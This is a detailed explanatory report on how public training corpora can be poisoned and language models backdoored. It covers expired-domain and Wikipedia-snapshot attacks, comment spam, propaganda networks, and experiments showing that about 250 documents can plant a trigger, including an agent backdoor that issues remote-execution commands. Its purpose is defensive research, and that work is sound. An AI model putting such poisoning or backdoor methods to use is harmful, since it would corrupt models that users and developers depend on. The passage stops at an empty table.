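# Defending crowd-curated public training corpora against poisoning and backdoors

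## What are crowd-curated training corpora, and what does it mean to poison one?

AI models that write text, recognise images or transcribe speech learn from examples. Developers gather the examples into a training dataset, or corpus, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output resembles them. For large models, most of the examples come from the public, including encyclopedia articles, forum threads, captioned photographs and program code. A crowd-curated corpus is a training dataset to which anyone can contribute by writing, uploading, labelling or selecting content. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves, and open contribution gives a poisoner an obvious way to do this.

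Developers came to depend on such material because there is so much of it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how training sets grew from thousands of carefully chosen examples to billions of samples from the web, too many for anyone to check each one by hand. Developers accepted the loss of quality because models tolerate ordinary mistakes well, but that does not show that they tolerate deliberate ones.

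### Four kinds of corpus

Some maintainers (the people or groups who decide what enters a dataset and publish it) release only an index dataset, which is a list of web addresses, usually with a caption or label for each. Users download the content themselves. Storage costs, privacy and copyright are all reasons to publish a dataset this way. In August 2026 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-BVD, a list of 1.3 billion video addresses with captions for some of the videos. Its cleaned-up image list, Re-LAION-5B, covers 5.5 billion pairs of images and texts, according to The Decoder. The list stays fixed, but the content at those addresses can change, so two people who download the same dataset a year apart may train on different data.

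A snapshot dataset avoids that problem because the maintainer publishes a fixed copy of changing content, so everyone gets the same file. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* contains the English and French Wikipedias as they stood in May 2026. The English edition receives an edit every six seconds on average, and the snapshot preserves whatever each article contained when it was copied, including a bad edit that volunteers removed minutes later. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large sample of the open web every month, publishes far larger snapshots.

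Archives of public code work much like snapshots, but they collect repositories, which are project folders whose owners control what goes into them. Anyone can create one. *The Stack v3*, published in July 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, contains code from 224 million repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. It records each project's name, the exact saved version and the number of users who marked it as a favourite. These details are a fair start on provenance, a checkable record of where data came from, who changed it and when.

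In the fourth kind, people give their contributions directly to the maintainer, knowing that a model will learn from them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two text examples, OpenAssistant and LMArena. More than 13,000 volunteers supplied conversations and ratings in 35 languages for OpenAssistant, while visitors to LMArena, a public website, compare the answers of two anonymous models. Mozilla's Common Voice collects speech in the same way. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (Mozilla Common Voice, 2026) lists recordings from 99,724 English speakers. Other volunteers listen to the clips and validate them, though about a quarter of the scripted recordings in the June 2026 edition had yet to be validated, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*.

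The corpora differ enormously in size. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how long one person would need to go through each, assuming one minute per page, article or code file, normal playback speed for recordings, and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Corpus | Maintainer | Contents | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v3, full version | Hugging Face | 43.9 billion file entries, 15.6 billion of them with their text | 130,000 |
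| Web crawl of November 2026 | Common Crawl | 2.2 billion pages, about 420 terabytes | 18,000 |
| LAION-BVD, the part LAION downloaded | LAION | 80 million videos, 13.5 million hours | 6,750 |
| English and French Wikipedia, May 2026 | Wikimedia Enterprise | 10.5 million articles | 87 |
| Common Voice 25.0, English | Mozilla Common Voice | 2.6 million clips, 3,766 hours | 2 |

A handful of people could listen to the whole English part of Common Voice in a few months, but no organisation could read one month's release of Common Crawl before the next appeared. Reviewers would also have to recognise false claims or flaws in other people's code as they read, which is harder than reading.

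### From contributor to model

Few developers disclose enough for an outsider to trace a document into a model. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data, code and intermediate versions behind a family of language models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025), so outsiders can follow a Wikipedia article through the whole process of building them.

A Wikipedia article starts with a contributor, who may be anonymous. The site owner, here the Wikimedia Foundation, and the volunteers who patrol recent edits determine whether the text stays up. Elsewhere on the web, the site owner is whoever currently holds the domain name. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 33.9 million registered domains in a single monthly crawl, and many of those sites also publish text from strangers, for instance in comment sections.

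The next step is to copy the content. Olmo 3 uses a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, which its developers reused from one of their older datasets. The models came out more than two and a half years later, so any error in the article on the day of the snapshot was still in the training data, even if editors had long since corrected it on the site. With an index dataset, each downloader fetches the content from the listed addresses, often with a third-party tool. Carlini and colleagues found that users of such lists almost never checked whether they had received what the maintainer originally saw.

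Software then extracts plain text. For Wikipedia, the Olmo team stripped the formatting and dropped every document of 25 words or fewer. For ordinary web pages, extraction tools try to remove menus and other boilerplate. Much of the provenance is lost at this step. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, most people who build a training corpus from Wikipedia flatten it into prose and lose the record of who made the latest revision and when.

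Filtering removes the most documents. The Olmo developers started with 252.6 billion documents from web crawls, and filters reduced them to 38.7 billion. Further steps removed duplicates, sorted pages by topic and scored their quality. The developers discarded the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. These filters are designed to detect poor or repetitive writing, not malicious writing.

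What remains goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text (a token) from a broad mass of data. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens followed, which included Wikipedia again, this time as questions and answers that another model had generated from it, along with study cards made from Reddit discussions. Post-training then turned the result into an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice problems. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a size of 23.7 terabytes for pretraining data and 180 gigabytes for post-training data. A contribution of fixed size therefore makes up about 130 times as large a share of the post-training data, which is one reason small collections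 of volunteer conversations and ratings deserve attention.

Control over this route is divided. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that site owners determine whether outsiders can put text on a page, crawl operators and developers determine whether that text gets captured, and developers alone determine what the filters keep. An outside attacker controls none of these steps, and the material may not survive them. Defending the route is also hard, because each defender sees only one part of it. The attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe work even when every maintainer and downloader is honest, because they exploit the handovers, where one party assumes that the content is still what another party approved.

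### Poisoning and its lookalikes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reference vocabulary of NIST, the US standards agency, though usage elsewhere varies. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies bad data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure. Public corpora raise the problem of data poisoning, since a stranger who edits Wikipedia can change the data but has no access to anyone's training code.

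A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can look ordinary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the example of a request for a Swiss recipe that makes the model give instructions for a bomb.

Besides planting a backdoor, an attacker might want to make the model worse at everything. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) describes this aim as hard to achieve and easy to notice, since it takes many bad examples and the damage shows up as lost accuracy. A third aim is to influence users by shifting the model's opinions. Graf and colleagues tested this with poison that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured whether the finished model favoured the same company. This attack uses no secret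 cue, so anyone who asks about the subject gets the slanted answer.

These aims overlap in practice. Graf and colleagues count it as degrading a model when an attacker makes it answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that people can learn nothing useful about those topics, but the mechanism is a backdoor. It helps to consider the attacker's goal separately from the conditions under which the behaviour appears, because those conditions largely determine whether a test will catch it.

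Many problems in public data arise without an attack. People make mistakes, and spammers write for search engines and human buyers. Bias can also be severe without anyone intending it. Ziems and colleagues report that 89 per cent of OpenAssistant's annotators identified as male, with a median age of 26, and that large web crawls lean heavily towards English. A model trained on such data will learn these biases. Poisoning differs because the contributor intends to change a model, but that intention is not recorded in the dataset.

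Marketing is a borderline case. In 2025 Common Crawl told businesses that they must get their content into AI training data if they want people to keep finding them. Read literally, the definition of poisoning covers a firm that follows this advice by publishing an honest product page, which seems too broad. It is better to count marketing as poisoning only when it is deceptive, such as when a firm makes false claims or uses accounts it secretly runs (Sybil accounts) to pose as many satisfied customers.

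Prompt injection is easier to distinguish from poisoning, at least in principle. It means placing malicious instructions in material that a trained model reads while in use, such as a web page or an email it is summarising. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive through outside content. The model's weights do not change, and the danger ends when the text is no longer in the model's input. Poisoning alters the weights, so it reaches every user of the model and persists after the original page is gone. The same text can still serve both purposes. Common Crawl examined 584,107 copies of llms.txt, a file in which websites offer guidance to AI models, from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few of them. These were presumably aimed at models that visit the site,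 but they are now also in a corpus.

### Why a few examples can matter, and why tests miss them

Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate large amounts of random error in their training labels, yet some attacks have worked by poisoning as little as 0.001 per cent of the data.

The explanation lies in how errors add up. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 photographs of dogs, and careless labelling gives 100 of them a wrong label, drawn at random from 1,000 possibilities. Hardly any wrong label turns up more than once or twice, while "dog" turns up 900 times. The mistakes pull the model in a hundred directions and mostly cancel out. Coordinated examples all pull the same way. If *k* planted documents attach the same false answer to some phrase, and *m* honest documents also contain that phrase, then the share of the evidence that favours the false answer is

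*k* / (*k* + *m*).

With ten planted documents, the share is about 0.1% if there are ten thousand honest ones and 100% if there are none. The size of the whole corpus does not affect it. This arithmetic is a simplification, because real networks also generalise from related text and partly forget what they saw early on. Still, it makes it less surprising that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in an experiment that Graf and colleagues cite.

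Developers normally judge a model by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Poisoning that makes a model worse overall lowers its scores, but poisoning that slants its opinion of two aircraft makers probably will not, because few benchmarks cover that topic. A backdoor is even harder to detect. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* explains that a backdoored model performs almost identically to a clean one until the trigger appears. Adding more test questions will not reveal the backdoor unless some of them contain the trigger.

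Researchers get round this by measuring the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the planted behaviour appears when its trigger is present. They can do so because they planted the trigger themselves. A developer who trains on a public corpus does not know whether there is a trigger, or what it would be.

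## Can outsiders get poisoned material into public corpora, and have they?

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume that an attacker can change the training data and study the resulting damage. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an outsider with little money could get anything into a dataset that people use. They measured two routes, the web addresses in index datasets and Wikipedia's snapshots. Later work on the subject mostly starts from their figures.

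### Expired domains in image datasets

Domain names are rented, and when the holder stops paying, anyone else can rent the name and decide what every address under it serves. An index dataset published years earlier still lists those addresses. Without breaking into anything, the new holder can therefore carry out split-view poisoning, which means changing what a listed address serves after the dataset's maintainers have looked at it. The captions are stored in the dataset and don't change, so the attacker controls only the images.

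Carlini and colleagues checked ten image datasets released between 2010 and 2022 for expired domains, counting a domain as expired if four lookups during 2022 all failed. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.5% for PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, and 0.3% for LAION-2B-en, from 2022. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

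At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, and many published attacks require no larger share.

Control of an address matters only if people still download from it, and most of these lists were years old. The researchers therefore bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They received about 15 million a month, and 77% of this traffic bore the signature of img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets. To exclude general web crawlers, they counted a dataset download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, spread over all six domains, and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. More than 800 downloads in six months met these criteria. Each could have delivered poisoned images, but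 the researchers' server answered every request with "not found".

The 800 downloads did not necessarily each lead to a trained model, and some were probably made by people who were only experimenting. The figures also describe the web of 2022 and 2023. Maintainers of six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes of the images, which let a downloader reject any file that has changed. But when Carlini and colleagues later examined three 2023 datasets released after their warning, none had hashes, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of the images were on expired domains.

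### Bad edits in Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia is different because volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so an attacker cannot keep control of a page. But developers train on snapshots of the site. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a bad edit that a snapshot captures before moderators revert it.

How often this would work depends on how well an outsider can predict when the copy will be made and on how long bad edits last. Wikimedia's copying procedure was regular enough to make the timing fairly easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues examined 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From the copy timing and these delays, they estimated that 6.5% of English articles were exposed.

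They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found a median of 8.2% and a range of 0.95% to 25.3%, with 22 of the 35 more exposed than English. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the copying easier to predict. This is unfortunate because developers of models for other languages tend to rely on Wikipedia more than developers of English models do.

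Carlini and colleagues themselves call such rates unlikely. They worked only from public records and made no edits, because they thought editing would be unethical. To poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia, an attacker would have to try every article, making millions of edits within about a day. Wikipedia limits how fast anyone can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses, so the campaign would fail long before that. It is better to read the 6.5% as the chance that one well-timed edit to a typical article gets through. That chance is worrying for someone who cares about a single subject, but much less so for the encyclopedia as a whole.

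The estimate is too low in one respect, because it is based on bad edits that somebody noticed and reverted. An attacker doesn't need to time a plausible falsehood that nobody notices, since it goes into every snapshot until someone corrects it. Holding a snapshot back for a day so that corrections can catch up would help against edits that are quickly reverted, but not against those that go unnoticed.

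### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the text collection used to train the Olmo 3 models. Nearly all the rest comes from web crawls. Graf and colleagues therefore studied comment sections, where strangers can add text to other people's pages. They also followed the text further than Carlini and colleagues had, through extraction and filtering.

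Their method, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

To estimate them, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system. In saved copies of the pages that had one, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers of about 40 words, then ran the copies through the extraction tool and filters that the Olmo developers had used. The table starts from 100,000 crawled pages and shows how many would still carry a planted comment after each step.

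| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the check for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and multiplying all the factors gives about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of 0.067%. The comparison is rough, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents in the processed corpus. Since the filters discard most pages, comments that survived on 0.13% of crawled pages would appear in more than 0.13% of what remained.

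However, 0.13% is a ceiling that assumes someone has commented on every page that has a comment section. A more realistic attacker wants a fixed number of documents. In an earlier experiment, 250 were enough for a backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into the corpus. That is a large spam campaign, but not an unusual one for comment spam.

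The filters did little to single out the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate barely improved. This is probably because the filters score each page as a whole, so a short comment under a long, well-written article passes or fails with the article, whatever the comment says.

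Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose, which proved a fairly good defence against crude poison. Garbled text survived rewriting in about 1% of documents and trigger phrases in about 7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%, presumably because they read like any other opinion and a faithful paraphrase preserves them. Small models that Graf and colleagues trained on such claims picked up the preference, though later training removed most of it in the larger ones.

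Advertising is another possible route, since an advertiser can place text on thousands of pages without asking their owners, but the researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty. A web page normally contains only a placeholder for an advertisement, which a script fills when a visitor opens the page in a browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots filled up, but three-quarters of them held a sealed frame from another site. Text extraction does not reach inside these frames, so they incidentally protect training data. The few slots that did contain readable text held only automatic suggestions from Google or stray fragments of code.

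The comment estimate depends on several assumptions. Graf and colleagues inserted their text into saved copies of pages for ethical reasons, so it never had to get past a live site's spam filter or moderator. They also treated every page with comments as open to an attacker, but in their survey of comment systems, only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03% of crawled pages, although spammers can register accounts. They tested one set of filters, which keeps only English, and used Common Crawl as a stand-in for the private crawlers of large AI companies. Another developer's filters might let through several times more of the inserted text, or almost none.

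### Looking for attacks

If these routes have been open for years, someone may already have used them. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of this in two of their datasets by searching for domains that had changed hands since the datasets' release and now served different images.

In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, the researchers found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. LAION-400M was harder to search because the web changes so much on its own. By August 2022, 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains served at least one altered image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is reassuring about large, clumsy attacks through expired domains, but it is only weak evidence against small ones and no evidence about attacks through Wikipedia,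 comments or code.

Since then, several groups have been accused of poisoning AI models or have announced that they are trying to. These cases are easy to overstate because a headline can conflate wanting to change models, getting material into a corpus and changing a model's behaviour. Each needs its own evidence, and so far the groups with the clearest intentions have shown the fewest results.

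### Protest campaigns and artists' tools

Poison Fountain is the most openly hostile campaign. It began in January 2026, and its organisers invite website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to pages of faulty material, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). SC Media describes this material as code with subtle logical errors. It reports that supporters regard poisoning as a necessary weapon against advanced AI and doubt that regulation can still work when the technology is so widely available. The members work for major American AI companies, according to an anonymous source cited by Futurism.

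By August the idea had spread well beyond one group, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described training data poisoning as both a form of protest and a real security concern. The intent is clear, but there appears to be no public evidence that Poison Fountain's pages have reached a particular corpus or made any model worse. The campaign has also chosen the harder goal of making models worse in general, and its faulty code is diluted by the code in hundreds of millions of public repositories. Publicity also makes the campaign easier to counter, because developers can look for material they have read about in the news.

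Artists have had tools of this kind for longer. Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago, make changes to a picture that people barely notice but that affect what a model learns from it. Glaze aims to stop a model from imitating the artist's style, and an artist who uses it may not want to harm the model in any other way. Nightshade aims to teach a model wrong associations, so that developers have a reason not to train on pictures without permission. This is data poisoning in the sense used here, whether or not it is justified. Crawlers have very likely collected some of these pictures, since artists post them in public, but nobody seems to have shown that the altered pictures have measurably damaged a commercial image model.

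### The Pravda network

The most discussed case is the state-linked Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for 34 European languages, cites an estimate that the network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024.

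Hardly anyone seems to read the network's sites. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The network does no reporting of its own. It copies from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded from this sort of evidence that the network was probably writing for chatbots, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming". The inference is reasonable, but a site with few readers could also be a failed propaganda site or an attempt to rank well in search engines.

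Evidence that the material has entered training corpora is mostly indirect. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia articles cite the network's sites. A false claim repeated in one of those articles could enter a Wikipedia snapshot and benefit from Wikipedia's reputation. The developers of TildeOpen blocked the network's domains from their training data, partly because of this danger and partly because EU sanctions required it. They believed that no one had filtered a training set for Russian state propaganda before. If they are right, other developers had only their general quality filters to keep it out.

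The claim that the network has changed chatbots' answers rests largely on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In early 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Critics objected that the audit was small and did not properly separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that mentioned it to debunk it.

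Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so one that cites a Pravda page has probably just found it in a search, and the model's weights may contain nothing from the Pravda network. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found little evidence of grooming and explained the references to Kremlin-linked sites by gaps in the available information. If respectable outlets have written nothing about a subject, a search returns whatever else exists.

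Studies from late 2026 fit this explanation, though their results differ. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on contested topics with little mainstream coverage. Both repeated false or disputed claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes a much larger automated audit, in which leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda far less than earlier work had suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap, since GDI deliberately chose subjects on which the propagandists had almost no competition.

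The third study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), counted sources instead of false claims in 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about that year's Latvian election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants find sources.

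The network's pages could still affect models through training. The number of competing documents matters there too, and nothing in a corpus would contradict a claim that only one network has published. But audits of chatbots that search the web cannot show whether training has had an effect. To show that, researchers would have to test models with web search switched off, or train one model with the network's pages and another without them.

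### State media and scams

Researchers have done some of that work for ordinary state media. Its publishers are open about who they are and it usually has a human audience, so it is better evidence of how public text can affect a model than of any plan to poison one.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web text, for pages from state-funded or state-run outlets, which include both the BBC and RT. Such pages made up 0.19% of the 2025 crawl in English. The share was far higher in languages with less text online, reaching 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. In both of those languages, more than half of the state media pages came from government-controlled outlets.

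The make-up of the English pages had also changed, with government-controlled outlets supplying 39% of them in 2013 and 93% in 2025. (Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year. With the 2022 classification, the rise is from 33% to 82%.) The latest jump came from independent broadcasters blocking AI crawlers, not from a surge of propaganda. Their pages disappeared from the crawl while the others stayed, which shows that a corpus can become more one-sided without anyone adding to it.

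In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how such text affects a model. They collected articles that Chinese newspapers had printed from government scripts, along with articles from an official app, and looked for long overlaps with the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training corpus. They found overlaps in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread across the web by copying, so a developer who blocked the official domains would miss most of the text.

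They then gave an open model, Llama 2, additional training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less. This is direct evidence that training on the scripted articles can change a model's answers, though this model was fairly small and had seen little Chinese before.

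The evidence for commercial models is circumstantial. The models could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from the state articles, which suggests that they had trained on those articles. Waight and colleagues also report, on their paper's companion website, a blind comparison in which nine people rated commercial models' Chinese-language answers about China as more favourable than the English ones in 75.3% of cases. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because Chinese writing that the state did not influence may also be more favourable to China than English writing is. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been unintentional, and worry more about what governments will do now that they know about it.

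The clearest case of harm to an individual is a fraud from November 2024, when a man asked ChatGPT to write a program for buying a cryptocurrency. The program sent the private key of his digital wallet to a scam website, and within half an hour he had lost about $2,500. The scammers had published fake technical documentation for their service on several sites that programmers trust, including GitHub and Stack Exchange.

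Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested in *Scam2Prompt* whether this was an isolated event. They took 28,570 web pages that security companies had listed as scams and had language models turn each page's content into a request a programmer might make. Four widely used models then wrote programs for these requests without searching the web. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to include a malicious address and tried them on seven newer models from 2025, which did the same between 12.9% and 47.3% of the time. These rates don't apply to everyday programming, because all the requests came from scam pages and the second set included only those that had misled all four original models.

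Chen and colleagues conclude that the addresses came from the models' training data, because the models had no access to the web. That is probably true of most of the addresses, but scammers like names that resemble those of real services, so a model that invents a plausible address might occasionally produce one that a scammer already uses. Only the companies that trained the models could check whether the addresses were in the training data.

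The scammers wanted to steal money and may not have considered AI models when they wrote their documentation. If so, this was not data poisoning in the strict sense. A maintainer still has the same job, because the pages are just as harmful in a corpus whatever the intent.

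## How much poison does it take, and does later training remove it?

Until late 2025, researchers usually measured the poison in pretraining data as a share of the whole. The main example is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which planted several kinds of backdoor in models of up to 7 billion parameters by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining data.

If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1% of the pretraining data, large models would be fairly safe. For Olmo 3, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,700 tokens each. But developers train larger models on more data. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount, so their experiments could not show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents.

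### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times.

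The poison taught the models to write gibberish after a particular cue. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the cue. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so fluent prose scores low and random symbols score high. An increase of 50 was enough to make the output visibly worse.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but in none of them with 100. With 250, the cue raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected.

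This is partly because, if no honest document contains the cue, none can teach the model a different response to it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any remaining dilution of the poison.

The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that made a model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Across shares of poison from 0.1% to 5% in a further stretch of pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

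Gibberish is easy to plant, because the model only has to stop making sense. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, says the team chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Writing insecure code or ignoring safety training on cue requires coherent output, and earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant. The main experiments also stopped at the end of pretraining, so they did not show that the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. The largest training set, 260 billion tokens, was less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's.

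### Does the number hold elsewhere?

No one appears to have publicly repeated the gibberish experiment at a similar scale, but several teams have tested the idea in other settings. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a model publisher who secretly trains an agent to leak its user's credentials. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but the threshold was much higher. The attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data.

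This supports the principle less strongly than it first seems to, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Chance also played a large part near the threshold, where four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

Model size and data quality can also affect how much poison an attack needs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that attacks on a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than attacks on one with 1.5 billion, although some of its results rest on a single run. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) studies models that match pictures to captions. With the share of poison held constant, attacks succeeded more often as the dataset grew, up to a plateau, so the share is not the only factor. Attacks on the noisier of the paper's two datasets needed more poison.

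The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour in one set of models, so defenders should not treat it as a general threshold. There is stronger evidence that developers cannot count on clean data to dilute a backdoor.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples, and it never showed the planted behaviour. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it showed the behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts that contained the cue. They attribute this to the contrast that the clean examples provide. If every example contains the cue, nothing in the data ties the behaviour to the cue rather than to the task as a whole. Clean examples show the same task without the cue or the behaviour, so the model can learn to associate the two.

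The effect depends on the clean data resembling the poison, and it still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing in clean data can weaken a fine-tuning attack if the defender has enough trusted data. For maintainers, the result from Clarke and colleagues means that a suspicious batch may look harmless when tested alone.

The share of poison does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and compared each model with a clean twin on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

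Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

The researchers prove that under ordinary smoothness conditions *a* should equal 2, so halving the share of poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Damage of this kind still shrinks as the share of poison shrinks, which works against campaigns such as Poison Fountain.

### A backdoor that survived clean training

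A planted behaviour harms users only if it remains in the finished product. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked one from pretraining to the finished agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then turned the models into command-line agents, which carry out requests by issuing commands to a computer. This post-training used no poisoned data. It consisted of example conversations, preference training (in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and practice on tasks with checkable results.

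The poison trained the agents to produce a command that would let an outsider run programs on the user's machine. The researchers tried one cue that could occur naturally in a user's request and another that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. They gave each agent about 1,000 test prompts per cue, with 32 tries at each prompt, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the command appeared at least once. The table shows the results for 0.1% poison after all post-training, averaged over three runs, alongside the rate for single tries.

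| Model size | Natural cue, at least once in 32 | Natural cue, single try | Inserted cue, at least once in 32 | Inserted cue, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
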